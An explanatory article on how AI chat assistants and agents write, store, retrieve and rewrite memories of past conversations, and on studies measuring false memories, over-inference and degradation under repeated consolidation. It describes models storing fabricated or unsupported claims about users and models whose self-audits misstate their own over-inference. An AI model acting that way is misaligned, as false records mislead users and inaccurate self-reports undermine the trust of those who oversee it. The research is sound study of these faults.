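# Hallucination in AI memory: how errors in summarising past conversations are stored and reinforced

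## How an AI system remembers past conversations

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can bring up things a user told them weeks or months earlier. The software around the assistant's language model stores text, much of it written by a language model, and supplies parts of it to the model in later conversations. The model itself does not retain the earlier conversations. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, often keep notes on their own work in the same way.

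Language models sometimes produce fluent statements that their input doesn't support, an error researchers call hallucination. When a model makes this error while writing a memory, the system stores the unsupported statement and uses it as a starting point for later conversations. Attackers can plant such statements, but models also produce them in ordinary use.

### Why the model needs stored text

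A language model computes each reply from its weights, the numerical parameters set during training, and its context, the text it receives for that reply. Chatting with a user does not change the weights. Even within one conversation, the model has the earlier messages only because the application sends them again with each new one. A new chat starts without them, which is why Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude without memory as "stateless".

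The simplest remedy would be to save every conversation verbatim and put them all into each new context, but many users' conversations would not fit. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window of Google's Gemini 3 is one million tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750,000 English words. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's account of how it personalises Gemini, a user's emails and photos alone often exceed this window by orders of magnitude. Chat logs are smaller, but someone who exchanges 5,000 words a day with an assistant would still fill the window in about five months.

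Even a log that fits in the model's context adds time and expense to each reply, because the model has to process the whole context. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement of June 2026, describes a memory system that has to serve hundreds of millions of users over several years. OpenAI could begin to offer the system to non-paying users only after cutting the computation it needed to about a fifth. A verbatim log also keeps every abandoned plan alongside the plan that replaced it, and the model would have to work out each time which one is current.

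Systems compress past conversations by using a model to write a shorter version of each one. Unlike verbatim copying, this requires selecting what matters and putting it into new words.

### The memory cycle

Suppose a user writes, "I'm cooking for my sister on Friday and she can't eat peanuts." The message and the assistant's reply go into the source transcript, the verbatim log of what was said or done.

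The writer model takes that transcript as input and produces one or more records, such as a fact, a summary or a lesson. Some systems run this step during the conversation, and others run it later in the background. Turning a conversation into separate statements is called extraction. A faithful record here would be "The user's sister can't eat peanuts." A writer model that attributes the restriction to the wrong person might produce "The user is allergic to peanuts", which also turns a dietary restriction into a medical condition.

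The record then goes into the store, which keeps memory outside the model's weights between conversations. The store is often a database that keeps an embedding with each record. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the record's meaning, which lets software find entries on similar subjects. A carefully designed system also attaches provenance, which identifies who said something, when, and in which passage. Without provenance, the allergy record looks the same whether the user stated the allergy or the writer got it wrong. A record can also remain after the evidence for it is gone. For example, when a Claude user deletes a conversation, Anthropic keeps the memory entries that came from it.

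Retrieval starts with a new message, such as a request for a quick noodle dish. The system searches for the stored records that best match the message, sometimes after rewording it as a search query. It usually matches by similarity of meaning, though some designs also favour records that are recent or have often been retrieved before. Systems with few records can skip the search and give the model all of them.

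The system then adds the chosen records to the context, along with the developer's instructions and the user's message. The answering model, which may be the same model that wrote the records, receives all this as one stretch of text. The old transcript is usually not included, so the model cannot check the record against it. It replies with a sesame noodle recipe and adds that it has left out the peanuts because of the user's allergy. An agent might instead act on the record, for instance by changing a grocery order.

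That reply becomes part of a new transcript, which the writer model then reads. If the user didn't correct the remark, the new transcript contains a statement of the allergy and no denial. The writer model may record the allergy a second time or treat the old record as confirmed. This is an example of reinforcement, which is any process in which using a record makes the system more likely to keep it, retrieve it, treat it as true or write it again. The model's weights don't change during this process.

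A little notation makes the loop easier to see. Let T(n) be the transcript of the nth conversation, M(n) the contents of the store after it, and W the writer model. Then

M(n) = W( M(n−1), T(n) ).

The assistant's replies in T(n) depend on M(n−1), because the answering model read records from that store before it replied. The writer can therefore carry an error from M(n−1) into M(n) either by keeping the old record or by picking up the error again from the assistant's replies.

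Some systems can bypass the writer by searching the transcripts directly. On Claude's paid plans, this search works alongside memory. The software finds relevant passages in past chats and adds them to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The reply links to the original chats. The answering model can still misread a passage, but the misreading does not change the original text.

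### The forms that stored memory takes

A running summary is a single text that the writer model revises as conversations accumulate. One line might read, "The user often cooks for family and wants recipes that take under half an hour." Claude's older memory feature, which Anthropic says a small number of organisations still use, is an example. It updates a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours and supplies it to every new conversation outside a project.

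Other systems store extracted facts as separate records, such as "The user's sister lives in Leeds." Mem0, an open-source memory system for AI agents, is a much-used example, and Chhikara and colleagues described its procedure in a 2025 paper. A model reads the latest pair of messages, with a summary of the conversation and some recent messages for background, and lists candidate facts. For each candidate the software fetches the most similar records already in the store. A model then chooses one of four operations:

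- **Add**, when the store has no equivalent record.
- **Update**, when the candidate enlarges on an existing record. "The user's sister is a nurse in Leeds" would replace the shorter version.
- **Delete**, when the candidate contradicts an existing record. News that the sister has left Leeds would remove the old entry.
- **No change**, when the store already holds the fact or the candidate adds nothing.

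Updating is a small case of consolidation, which merges or rewrites existing records into new ones that are usually shorter or more general. The system chooses which operation to perform by comparing the candidate record with those already stored. It does not check the transcript during this comparison, so a mistaken candidate can displace a correct record by contradicting it.

A user profile describes the person under set headings, for example "Home: Leeds. Diet: no peanuts. Style: short answers." It records traits without the occasions on which they came up. This keeps the profile compact, but a request meant for one evening can easily be stored as a lasting preference.

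Agents write lessons from their past tasks. After a failed programming task, an agent might write, "Run the database migration before the tests, or the tests will fail." The transcript is a log of actions and results, and the lesson adds a claim about what caused the failure, which a single run seldom establishes.

A hint is a short text that a model generates from compressed memory to guide a search or the answering model. For the noodle request, it could be "Check the user's nut allergy before suggesting recipes." The system may discard a hint after one question, but the hint still influences which records the search returns for that question.

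### False memory and other failures

A false memory is a record containing a claim that the source transcript does not support. It appears to users as a wrong or odd reply, but several other faults can produce similar replies.

| Failure | In the conversation | In the store | Later reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memory | The user's sister can't eat peanuts | "The user is allergic to peanuts" | Leaves peanuts out of the user's own lunch |
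| Forgetting | The user's sister can't eat peanuts | No record | Suggests peanut satay for dinner with the sister |
| Stale memory | The user is in Singapore this week | "The user is in Singapore" | Recommends Singapore take-out a month later |
| Invented answer | The user's sister can't eat peanuts | "The user's sister can't eat peanuts" | Claims that the user and the sister both have the allergy |

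A stale memory was true when the writer model recorded it but is no longer true. OpenAI uses the Singapore case to illustrate this problem. An invented answer is an error that the answering model makes even though the stored record is accurate. The error lasts only as long as the conversation, unless the writer model later records it from the new transcript, which turns it into a false memory.

The boundaries are not always this clear. For example, a user says "I don't usually eat steak" and the writer records "The user doesn't eat steak." This is a false memory by the definition above, because the record is a stronger claim than the user made, although one could call it forgetting since a word was dropped.

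Telling these failures apart is even harder from outside the system, as Venkatachary's list of known faults in Google's Personal Intelligence shows. The feature draws on Gmail and Google Photos as well as chats, so not all of these errors concern conversations. The model may infer from a receipt that a user enjoys heavy metal when the tickets were a present for a brother. It may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner whom the user has left, or recommend a steakhouse a week after the user said that they don't usually eat steak. The anniversary suggestion appears to come from outdated information. The heavy-metal inference could be a false stored record or a bad guess made while replying, and the steakhouse recommendation could result from a correction that the system never saved, failed to retrieve, or retrieved but didn't apply. Only someone who can compare the reply, the stored record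 and the source can identify the cause.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's first memory feature in April 2024. It kept a list of saved items, which the model updated only during a conversation and usually on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added what it calls dreaming, a background process that reads across many past chats and writes memory from them without waiting for a request. The June 2026 version builds the whole system on that process. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes the result as a broader summary that the system continually updates, with the older list still available to some users. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. It does not keep every detail, and it looks for past context only when that seems likely to improve a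 reply. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may not cover everything that memory can draw on.

Dreaming also rewrites records as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip ends. This keeps the record from going stale, but the end of July doesn't prove that the user went. If the user cancelled the trip without mentioning it, the revision would replace an accurate record of the plan with a false claim that the trip happened. Venkatachary reports a closely related fault at Google, where the model often takes a confirmation email as proof that the user attended the event.

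Claude's current memory works on a shorter cycle. It saves separate topics during a conversation, so if a deadline changes in one chat, the next chat already has the correct date. Anthropic turns the feature on by default for Free, Pro and Max accounts, as it explained in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026). By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, so it should not store the peanut allergy unless the user opts in. This rule is an admission check, a test that a record must pass before it is stored. It checks the record's subject but does not check whether the user ever said it.

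Gemini refers to a user's saved chats and generates what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* calls "personalised insights" from them. It can also keep details that the user asks it to remember. In November 2026, Google began rolling out a memory summary that users can read and edit. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the official release covered adult subscribers in the United States, although the feature also worked on a free account elsewhere.

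General tests of memory do not measure how often these products store something false. Windows Report relayed the results of OpenAI's own evaluation in *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* (June 2026). ChatGPT's factual recall was 67.9% for the 2025 system and 82.8% for the new one, and accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. In the recall test, the model has to give a reply that depends on a fact about the user, and it earns credit for using that fact correctly. It would lose the same credit whether its record of the fact was missing, false or misused.

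## How the summarising model records things that were not said

A summarising model can make mistakes both in choosing what to keep and in rewording it, and even a short conversation has several points where this can happen.

### Six errors in one conversation

In an invented exchange of six messages, a user writes, "My dad is moving to Lisbon in March and I'm helping him find a flat." The assistant suggests that he rent for a year before buying. "Maybe," the user answers. "He said yes to a place in Alfama last week, then saw the stairs and pulled out." The assistant suggests a building with a lift and asks whether the user will be able to visit. "I'll fly over every month if my boss lets me work from there," the user writes, and the assistant offers to draw up a list of flats.

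Each record in the right-hand column is a false memory that a writer model could produce from those messages.

| Error | What the conversation supports | What the writer model stores |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Nobody mentioned money | "The father's budget is €1,200 a month" |
| Guess stored as a statement | He pulled out after seeing the stairs | "The father has trouble walking" |
| Wrong person | The father is moving | "The user is moving to Lisbon in March" |
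| Suggestion stored as a decision | The assistant proposed renting first and the user said "maybe" | "The user has decided that the father should rent for a year" |
| Lost condition | Monthly visits depend on the user's boss | "The user will fly to Lisbon every month" |
| Omission that changes the meaning | The father accepted a flat and then turned it down | "The father accepted a flat in Alfama" |

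The budget has no source in the transcript. Language models produce likely text, and notes about a flat search usually mention a budget. A model is probably more prone to invent one when it has to fill in a profile with set headings, since completed profiles rarely leave "Budget" blank.

The remark about walking has only weak support. The father may have a bad knee, but there could be another reason, such as owning a piano. A reason is more useful than the event alone for finding the next flat, so a summarising model instructed to save useful information will tend to add one. The record then contains the conclusion without the evidence for it.

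The summarising model makes mistakes about people because each record has to stand alone. In conversation, "he" and "my dad" are clear from what came before, but a separate record has to name its subject. Most records in a personal store begin with "The user", so the model can record a fact about someone else as a fact about the user. *MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example in which a user mentions that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The model turns this into the general claim that ibuprofen is effective for headaches. If it also drops a warning that the drug can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, the stored advice could hurt someone.

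The summarising model usually reads both sides of the conversation, so it can record the assistant's idea about renting as the user's decision. Assistants tend to write more than users and to sound more definite. Users often move on without accepting or rejecting a suggestion, and a model that has to record some outcome may record the only proposal in the conversation.

Conditions take many words to keep. "If my boss lets me work from there" is eight of the thirteen words in the user's sentence, and the other five are still grammatical without it.

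The error in the record about Alfama is the hardest of the six to catch, because the father did accept the flat at first. Someone checking the record against the transcript would find a sentence that supports it, and would have to read on to learn that he changed his mind. Systems that extract facts from a few messages at a time can make the same error if the acceptance and the refusal fall in different batches, even if the model extracts the facts in each batch correctly.

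### How readily models guess about a user

Researchers have measured guessing in more detail than the other errors. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 language models three facts about an invented user and asked them for something personalised. One of the 150 users said that he worked as a software engineer at a Seattle start-up, had gone rock climbing at the weekend, and had a cat that knocked over his coffee. Each user had a profile of 15 attributes, most of which the models never saw.

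Every model did six tasks for every user. It chose a birthday gift, wrote a dating profile, planned a weekend in an unfamiliar city, said what most stressed the user, wrote a letter of recommendation and described the user's home. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, then picked out each claim about the user and put it into one of four classes:

- **Grounded** claims repeat what the user said, such as that he enjoys rock climbing.
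- **Reasonable** claims go one common-sense step further. A user who is still watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl.
- **Stereotype** claims rely on a group the user belongs to. An engineer's flat must have a modern, functional design.
- **Fabricated** claims have no basis in the three facts, such as that the climber with the cat wants to meet someone who shares his passion for adventure.

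The last two classes count as over-inference, so that

over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) / all claims.

Across 143,616 claims, the average over-inference rate for the 12 models was 41.6%, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Fabricated claims outnumbered stereotypes by about three to one. The rate varied more by task than by model. It was lowest for choosing a gift, at 27.0%, because the model could work from a stated hobby, and highest for describing the home, at 57.8% (the paper's abstract puts the top of the range at 59%). Letters of recommendation came second, at 48.2%, because a convincing letter has to mention achievements and the three casual remarks about work and pets included none.

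A human annotator classified 400 of the claims without knowing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge on whether a claim was over-inference 95% of the time. This is good support for the labels, though it comes from only one annotator.

The judge assigned the labels from the three facts alone, so a guess counted as over-inference even if it matched the hidden profile. The rates therefore do not measure how often the guesses were false. Judging from the stated facts alone is the right standard for memory, since a memory system has no hidden profile to consult, and a memory with no basis in the conversation can still happen to be true. But the tasks also invited guesses. Someone who asks an assistant to describe a home it has never seen is asking for a guess, and most people would know that they were getting one.

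It is also unclear how closely such answers resemble stored records. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues asked each model to list what it could infer from the three facts and to mark which claims were inferences. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those claims incorrect. "Incorrect" may be a looser standard than "unsupported", but the gap between the two tests is still large. A writer model's task is close to this easier test if it has to list the facts in a conversation, but closer to describing the flat if it has to fill in a personality profile.

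Only a small pilot tested memory. The models received eight messages from a user, one at a time, and after each one revised a stored profile with fields for observations, preferences, personality traits, demographics and predictions. In 9 of the 12 models, the number of inferred attributes grew in nearly a straight line. GPT-5.5's profiles had an average of 18.5 attributes after the first message and 125 after the eighth, and Claude Opus 4.6's grew from 15.5 to 104.5. The five fastest-growing profiles lost between 0.4% and 5% of their attributes per round. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4-nano discarded most of theirs each time, so their profiles hardly grew.

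The pilot used two invented users, and its prompt told the models not to remove earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. One would expect the number of entries to grow under that instruction, particularly with a field named "predictions". The pilot also did not sort the stored attributes into supported and unsupported ones. It is more telling that Sun and colleagues never saw a model withdraw an inference in response to a later message that contradicted it, although the prompt allowed this. GPT-5.5, for example, inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept the entry after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

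The study had each model audit its own answers, a test similar to having it check for guesses before storing them. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge classed 48.7% that way. Kimi K2.5 classed 58.2% of its claims as over-inference, compared with the judge's 43.1%. Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to commit more, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Twelve models are too few to establish this, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to just above zero.

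Self-audit worked better within a single model. When one answer has above-average over-inference and another has below-average, the model's own audit ranks them correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. A developer could use audit scores to decide which of a model's claims to inspect first, but not to choose the most trustworthy writer model.

### What ChatGPT stored about its users

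Tests with invented users can show that models guess, but not what a commercial product keeps. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to showing this by examining memories that ChatGPT had written about real people. Eighty regular ChatGPT users donated copies of their data, which they had a right to obtain under European data protection law. The data contained 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 users. The study predates OpenAI's change of June 2026 and covers only items that ChatGPT saved during a conversation.

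ChatGPT created 96% of these users' memory entries without being asked. Dash and colleagues searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", and found an explicit request behind only 84 entries. The search would have missed requests worded differently, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

The study also found psychological content, meaning emotions, beliefs, intentions and desires, in 52% of the entries. Desires were the most common and appeared in 73% of the psychological entries. The 52% figure describes what the entries are about, not how much ChatGPT made up. For example, "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation" counts as psychological even though the user may have typed almost exactly that. The figure also leaves out errors that are not psychological, such as getting someone's job wrong.

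An entry that goes beyond the user's words may still be correct. One participant asked, "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." Most people who make that request like Nirvana, but some are putting together a playlist for somebody else. The entry is probably a good inference, but a later reader can't tell from the entry that it is an inference.

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well each user's conversation history supported the entries. It rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Two of the researchers rated 50 examples themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on about 94% of them.

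That figure could be too high. Some participants had uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see, so when ChatGPT took a person's name from one of those files, the entry looked unsupported. The figure could also be too low, because GPT-4o checked each entry against a history that included ChatGPT's own earlier memories. If ChatGPT stored a false statement in May and repeated it in June, the May entry would count as support for the June one. The average rating rose from 3.4 out of 5 when GPT-4o saw only the latest message to 4.25 when it saw the full history. Much of that rise must come from users' earlier messages, but the published averages don't separate their effect from that of the earlier memories.

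The paper's more reassuring finding, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote, comes from a weaker test that measures how many of a memory's words also occur in the user's text. "The user is moving to Lisbon in March" shares six of its eight words with the message about the father, so it would score well.

In one entry in the study, a suggestion seems to have been stored as a decision. A user asked ChatGPT to change somebody's occupation to something more interesting, but not travel writer or photographer. The resulting memory reads that the occupation "has been changed to a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand". GPT-4o, which was given only the user's latest message in this case, rated the entry weakly supported. The new job presumably came from ChatGPT's reply, and the entry does not record whether the user liked it.

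### Testing each stage against a known answer

With real conversations, a researcher has to decide afterwards what the writer model should have stored. For *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) first wrote down what a memory system should learn about each invented user, then generated conversations containing that information. They could therefore score the stored records themselves, whereas earlier tests of memory had scored only the final answers.

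Chen and colleagues started with 20 users, each with a background, current circumstances and six to eight preferences. They gave each user a life story with career changes, illnesses and shifts in taste, and broke it into dated events. For every event, they listed reference memories, which record what a system should store and, for an update, what it should replace. A model then wrote the conversation around that list. The last step was to add 3,467 questions, some of which are about details nobody mentioned or contain a false premise.

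The conversations also include 2,648 distractors, in which the assistant mentions a false but plausible memory and the user neither confirms nor denies it. In one example, the assistant refers to the support of "your friends Linda and Mark". The user thanks it and talks about Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark. The distractors directly test whether a writer model attributes the assistant's statements to the user.

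HaluMem-Medium, the shorter version of the test, has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. Eight annotators checked 700 of its sessions, over half the total, and judged 95.7% of the reference memories and questions correct. HaluMem-Long extends this to a million tokens per user by adding unrelated material such as maths problems and general-knowledge questions.

For extraction, the main measures are:

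- recall = reference memories correctly extracted / reference memories that the system should have extracted
- accuracy = sum of the scores of all extracted records / number of extracted records
- target precision = sum of the scores of records that match a reference memory / number of such records
- false memory resistance = distractors ignored / all distractors

The scores run from 0 to 1 and allow half marks for a partly correct memory. A weighted version of recall gives more credit for important memories. Chen and colleagues also combine recall R and target precision P into one score, F1 = 2RP / (R + P), which is high only if both R and P are high.

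Updating is scored by the system's correct, wrong and missed updates, each divided by the number of updates it should have made. Question answering is scored the same way, with correct, wrong and missing answers each divided by the number of questions.

The tested systems were Mem0, a version of Mem0 that also stores links between records as a graph, and four other memory systems called Memobase, MemOS, Supermemory and Zep. GPT-4o wrote the answers for all of them and also did the scoring. These are the results on HaluMem-Medium, in per cent:

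| System | Recall | Accuracy | Distractors ignored | Updates correct | Answers correct | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 53.0 | 19.2 |
| Mem0 with graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 55.7 | 24.5 | 54.7 | 19.3 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 35.3 | 30.0 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 15.2 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 54.1 | 22.2 |
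| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 |

Zep has no extraction scores because its software offers no way to list everything it stored from a session. Several people helped create both the benchmark and MemOS, which scores highest on recall, updating and answers. An independent group should repeat the comparison before anyone uses it to rank products, although this overlap doesn't invalidate the results.

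Accuracy scores are low mostly because the systems store a great deal that the reference list does not contain. This somewhat qualifies Chen and colleagues' reading of the low scores as a sign of frequent hallucination. Records that match a reference memory have a target precision between 86% and 92%, while the published counts imply that the remaining records earned only about 4% to 15% of the available marks, depending on the system.

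It is harder to say how much of that surplus is false. The benchmark defines the extraction task as avoiding "fabricated or irrelevant memories", which are different faults. "The user asked about the French Revolution" is true, though it may be irrelevant. The longer test suggests that some of the surplus is irrelevant. With the added maths and trivia, Supermemory stored 77,134 records, up from 22,551, and its accuracy fell from 61% to 30%.

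The distractors give a cleaner measure of false memory, because the user never confirmed them. MemOS stored about 55% of the distractors on the shorter test and 71% on the longer one. Mem0 stored 43% on the shorter test and 12% on the longer one, but its recall also fell from 43% to 3%. It avoided false memories on the longer test by storing almost nothing. A system that stored nothing at all would have perfect resistance, so this measure means little without recall.

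### How a writing error reaches the reply

Chen and colleagues describe the path from conversation to answer as a chain of functions. If D is the dialogue and q a question, then

store = U( E(D) )
answer = A( R(store, q), q )

where E extracts records, U updates the store, R retrieves from it and A writes the answer. If E drops the father's refusal of the flat, no later stage can restore it, because none of them reads D. Here, at least, errors don't need to grow in order to do harm.

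The effect is plain in the updating scores. A system can't revise a record it never made, and the share of updates that the systems missed ranged from 37% for MemOS to 94% for Memobase. The rate of wrong updates stayed below 2% for every system, which sounds excellent, but most had attempted few updates. Counting only the updates that a system did make, about 10% of Memobase's were wrong, against less than 1% of MemOS's. (Repeated updating can do damage of its own, which a single correct-or-wrong score does not capture.)

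Systems with better recall also tended to answer more questions correctly. MemOS came first on both measures and Memobase last, with the others close together in between. This pattern fits the chain from extraction to answers, but the five systems differ in many ways, so it can't show how much of the gap in answers came from extraction. A better test would be to put the reference memories into each system's store by hand and count how many answers improved.

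Ha and colleagues traced individual errors instead. They used LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations with questions about them, and compared each wrong answer with the retrieved records, the full store and the original conversation. They attributed each error to the first stage that failed. For example, if the store held the evidence but the search didn't return it, they classed the error as a retrieval failure.

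The source of the errors depends strongly on the kind of question. When the conversation did not contain the answer and the system should have declined to give one, 97.7% of the errors began at the writing stage, when an unsupported or overgeneralised record entered the store. When the conversation did contain the answer, 63.8% of the errors began in retrieval. So false records seem to matter most when a user asks about something they never told the assistant. The method probably overstates the first figure a little, because it attributes each error to the earliest fault found, and the answering model might have invented an answer even without the faulty record.

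The answering model can also fail when every earlier step has worked. *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, a paper by Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, builds its classification of memory failures around that possibility. It divides the failures into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. These terms describe the system's answers rather than its stored records, so they do not correspond exactly to the six errors in the Lisbon conversation. In an omission, for example, the model admits that it could not find the information, whereas the record that leaves out the father's refusal gives no sign that anything is missing. A confabulation, which corresponds to the invented answer described earlier, is a wrong answer that the model gives even though the right one is in its context.

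Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya tested a system built on the open model Qwen3-32B with LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about past chats. Three annotators labelled all 500, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The system answered 24.9% correctly, about the same as a commercial memory product based on GPT-3.5. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya conclude that better retrieval should reduce omissions but not confabulation.

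Results from *ETAMem* (2026), which describes a newer memory system, suggest that the problem shrinks but does not disappear in a better system than the one that scored only 24.9%. For 14.8% of the questions on a version of the same test, the newer system retrieved the necessary evidence but still answered wrongly. The paper attributes this to trouble combining several pieces of evidence. Failing to add up three purchases from three different chats is a different error from making something up, but a category defined only by the presence of the right answer in the context would include both. On LoCoMo, 60.4% of the newer system's errors involved missing or incomplete evidence, close to the share that Ha and colleagues traced to retrieval.

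The difference between these failures matters less for stored memory, because the writer model can record any wrong reply from the next transcript, much as it records HaluMem's distractors.

### From test scores to error rates in use

None of these results measures how often an assistant stores something false about an ordinary user. That rate depends on how often risky situations arise as well as on how the writer model handles them. Suppose situation k, such as a remark about a relative or an unanswered suggestion, comes up f(k) times in a hundred rounds of conversation, and the model gets it wrong with probability e(k). The expected number of false memories in those rounds is then the sum of f(k) × e(k) over all such situations. A synthetic test can estimate e(k) for the conversations it contains, but not f(k), which its designers choose.

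HaluMem-Medium has one distractor for about every eleven rounds of conversation, so a system that stores 55% of them would store nearly five false memories in a hundred rounds. If a real assistant recalled something wrongly in a reply once in a thousand rounds, and the user did not correct it, the same system would store one false memory in about 1,800 rounds. Nobody has published how often real assistants make such errors, so both figures are compatible with the benchmark.

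The error probabilities may not carry over to real use either. The people in HaluMem have orderly careers and mention what the system needs to know, because a model wrote their messages from a list of reference memories. Real users paste in other people's emails, ask questions on behalf of friends, write fiction in the first person and abandon a plan in one chat without mentioning it in the next. Any of these could raise the error rate. The rate could also be lower in real use, because HaluMem is designed to trip systems up and many everyday requests contain little personal information to get wrong.

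HaluMem used GPT-4o to refine the users' profiles, write the answers and score the results. If GPT-4o tends to misread a certain kind of sentence, its scoring could miss the same misreading in the systems' records. Annotators checked the reference memories and questions, but this does not show whether GPT-4o scored the systems' records correctly.

LongMemEval also has problems, according to *Convomem Benchmark* (2025). Its user preference category has only 30 questions, giving a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points, and some subgroups have as few as six. Its padding conversations come from other datasets, so a system might find the relevant passages partly because they read differently from the rest. The system would not have that advantage with one person's chat history. HaluMem-Long also borrows much of its padding.

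The ChatGPT study avoids most of these difficulties, and its estimate that 9% of entries had weak support or none is the closest available figure to a rate in actual use. However, it covers 65 people who were willing to donate their chats, and an older version of one product. GPT-4o and the researchers rated the entries, but the participants, who could have said which were true, did not. Checking entries one at a time is also more likely to catch errors that make an entry look odd, so a record like "The father accepted a flat in Alfama" would probably have passed.

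## How repeated rewriting distorts a stored memory

Each time a model consolidates stored records, it can make the same kinds of error as when the records were first written, and it can build on errors already in them.

### What the model can check

In the memory cycle M(n) = W( M(n−1), T(n) ), earlier conversations affect the new memory only through M(n−1). The model can therefore compare its new version with the previous one, but not with what people said in those earlier conversations. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro et al., 2026) uses an update of the same form to describe how an agent's memory changes over its working life. A system that keeps its transcripts could reread them at every update, but it would then lose much of what compression saves.

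Suppose the father who is moving to Lisbon turned down the flat in Alfama because his piano wouldn't go up the stairs, but the user doesn't mention the piano at first.

1. After the first conversation, the model writes, "The father turned down a flat because he has trouble with stairs."
2. In the second, the user asks for a hotel in Porto, close to the station, for the two of them. The model combines this with the stored sentence and writes, "The father has limited mobility and needs to stay close to transport."
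3. In the third, the user asks what it costs to ship an upright piano to Portugal. The model writes, "The father has limited mobility and will need help moving his piano."

The third conversation contains the missing explanation. A model with all three transcripts could have connected the piano with the stairs, but by then the stored memory no longer mentions the stairs. The third version is a sensible reading of what the model received. The early mistake persists because the model interprets each new conversation in a way that fits it.

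Small losses also add up. If each rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping a detail, and the rewrites are independent, the detail has a 36% chance of surviving 50 of them (0.98^50). Once lost, it returns only if the user mentions it again. A false claim can also disappear this way, but "limited mobility" is vague enough to fit almost anything the user later says about travel or housing, which probably helps it last.

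### Lessons rewritten from correct solutions

The most detailed study of repeated rewriting looks at the lessons that agents write about tasks. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave models useful experience, had them turn it into lessons, and tested whether the lessons helped.

Zhang and colleagues' main test, ARC-AGI Stream, uses puzzles made of coloured grids. The model receives several pairs of grids and has to write a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting shapes, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven changes, such as recolouring or mirroring. The researchers generated the puzzles themselves, so they had a correct solution to each and knew which ones belonged together.

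One study compared two ways of writing lessons from the same experience. In one-pass consolidation, the model reads all the experience and writes the memory once. In streamed consolidation, it reads the experience in batches and updates the memory after each one, as an agent in everyday use would have to. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, streamed memories led to scores 17 to 38 percentage points lower than one-pass memories. Both methods used the same experience, so the difference must come from how the models processed it.

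The paper's headline result concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model received the correct solutions to those same puzzles, wrote lessons from them and tried the puzzles again. Accuracy stayed at or near 100% with one-pass consolidation but fell to about 54% after ten rounds of streamed updates. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of the problems. The body gives 54% as the accuracy, which means that about 46% fail. (One figure puts the accuracy at 52.6%, or 10 of the 19.)

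When puzzles are selected because a model solved them, the model will have solved some by luck and would miss a few of those on a second attempt, even without a memory. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass consolidation and 55.8% with streaming. That gap is much larger than variation between runs would produce, but only about a third of the original gap.

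They also widened the test to 33 puzzles, taking every one that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after round 1 | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after round 10 | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The first row suggests how much luck the smaller test involved. If the 33 puzzles include the original 19, and GPT-5.4 could reliably solve those 19, the average without memory would have been at least 79%.

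The score of 33 out of 33 follows from how Zhang and colleagues chose the puzzles, but luck can't explain the 11 that GPT-5.4 never solved after round 1. A model that solves a puzzle half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of failing it ten times in a row. Average accuracy barely changed in round 1, so the model must have solved the other 22 puzzles more often, about 83% of the time. The first lessons seem to have made both its successes and its failures more consistent. By round 10, its accuracy on the puzzles it could still solve had dropped to about 64%.

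The decline persisted even with stronger models and more freedom to manage their memory. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control of their own memory through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and tested each on 50 puzzles.

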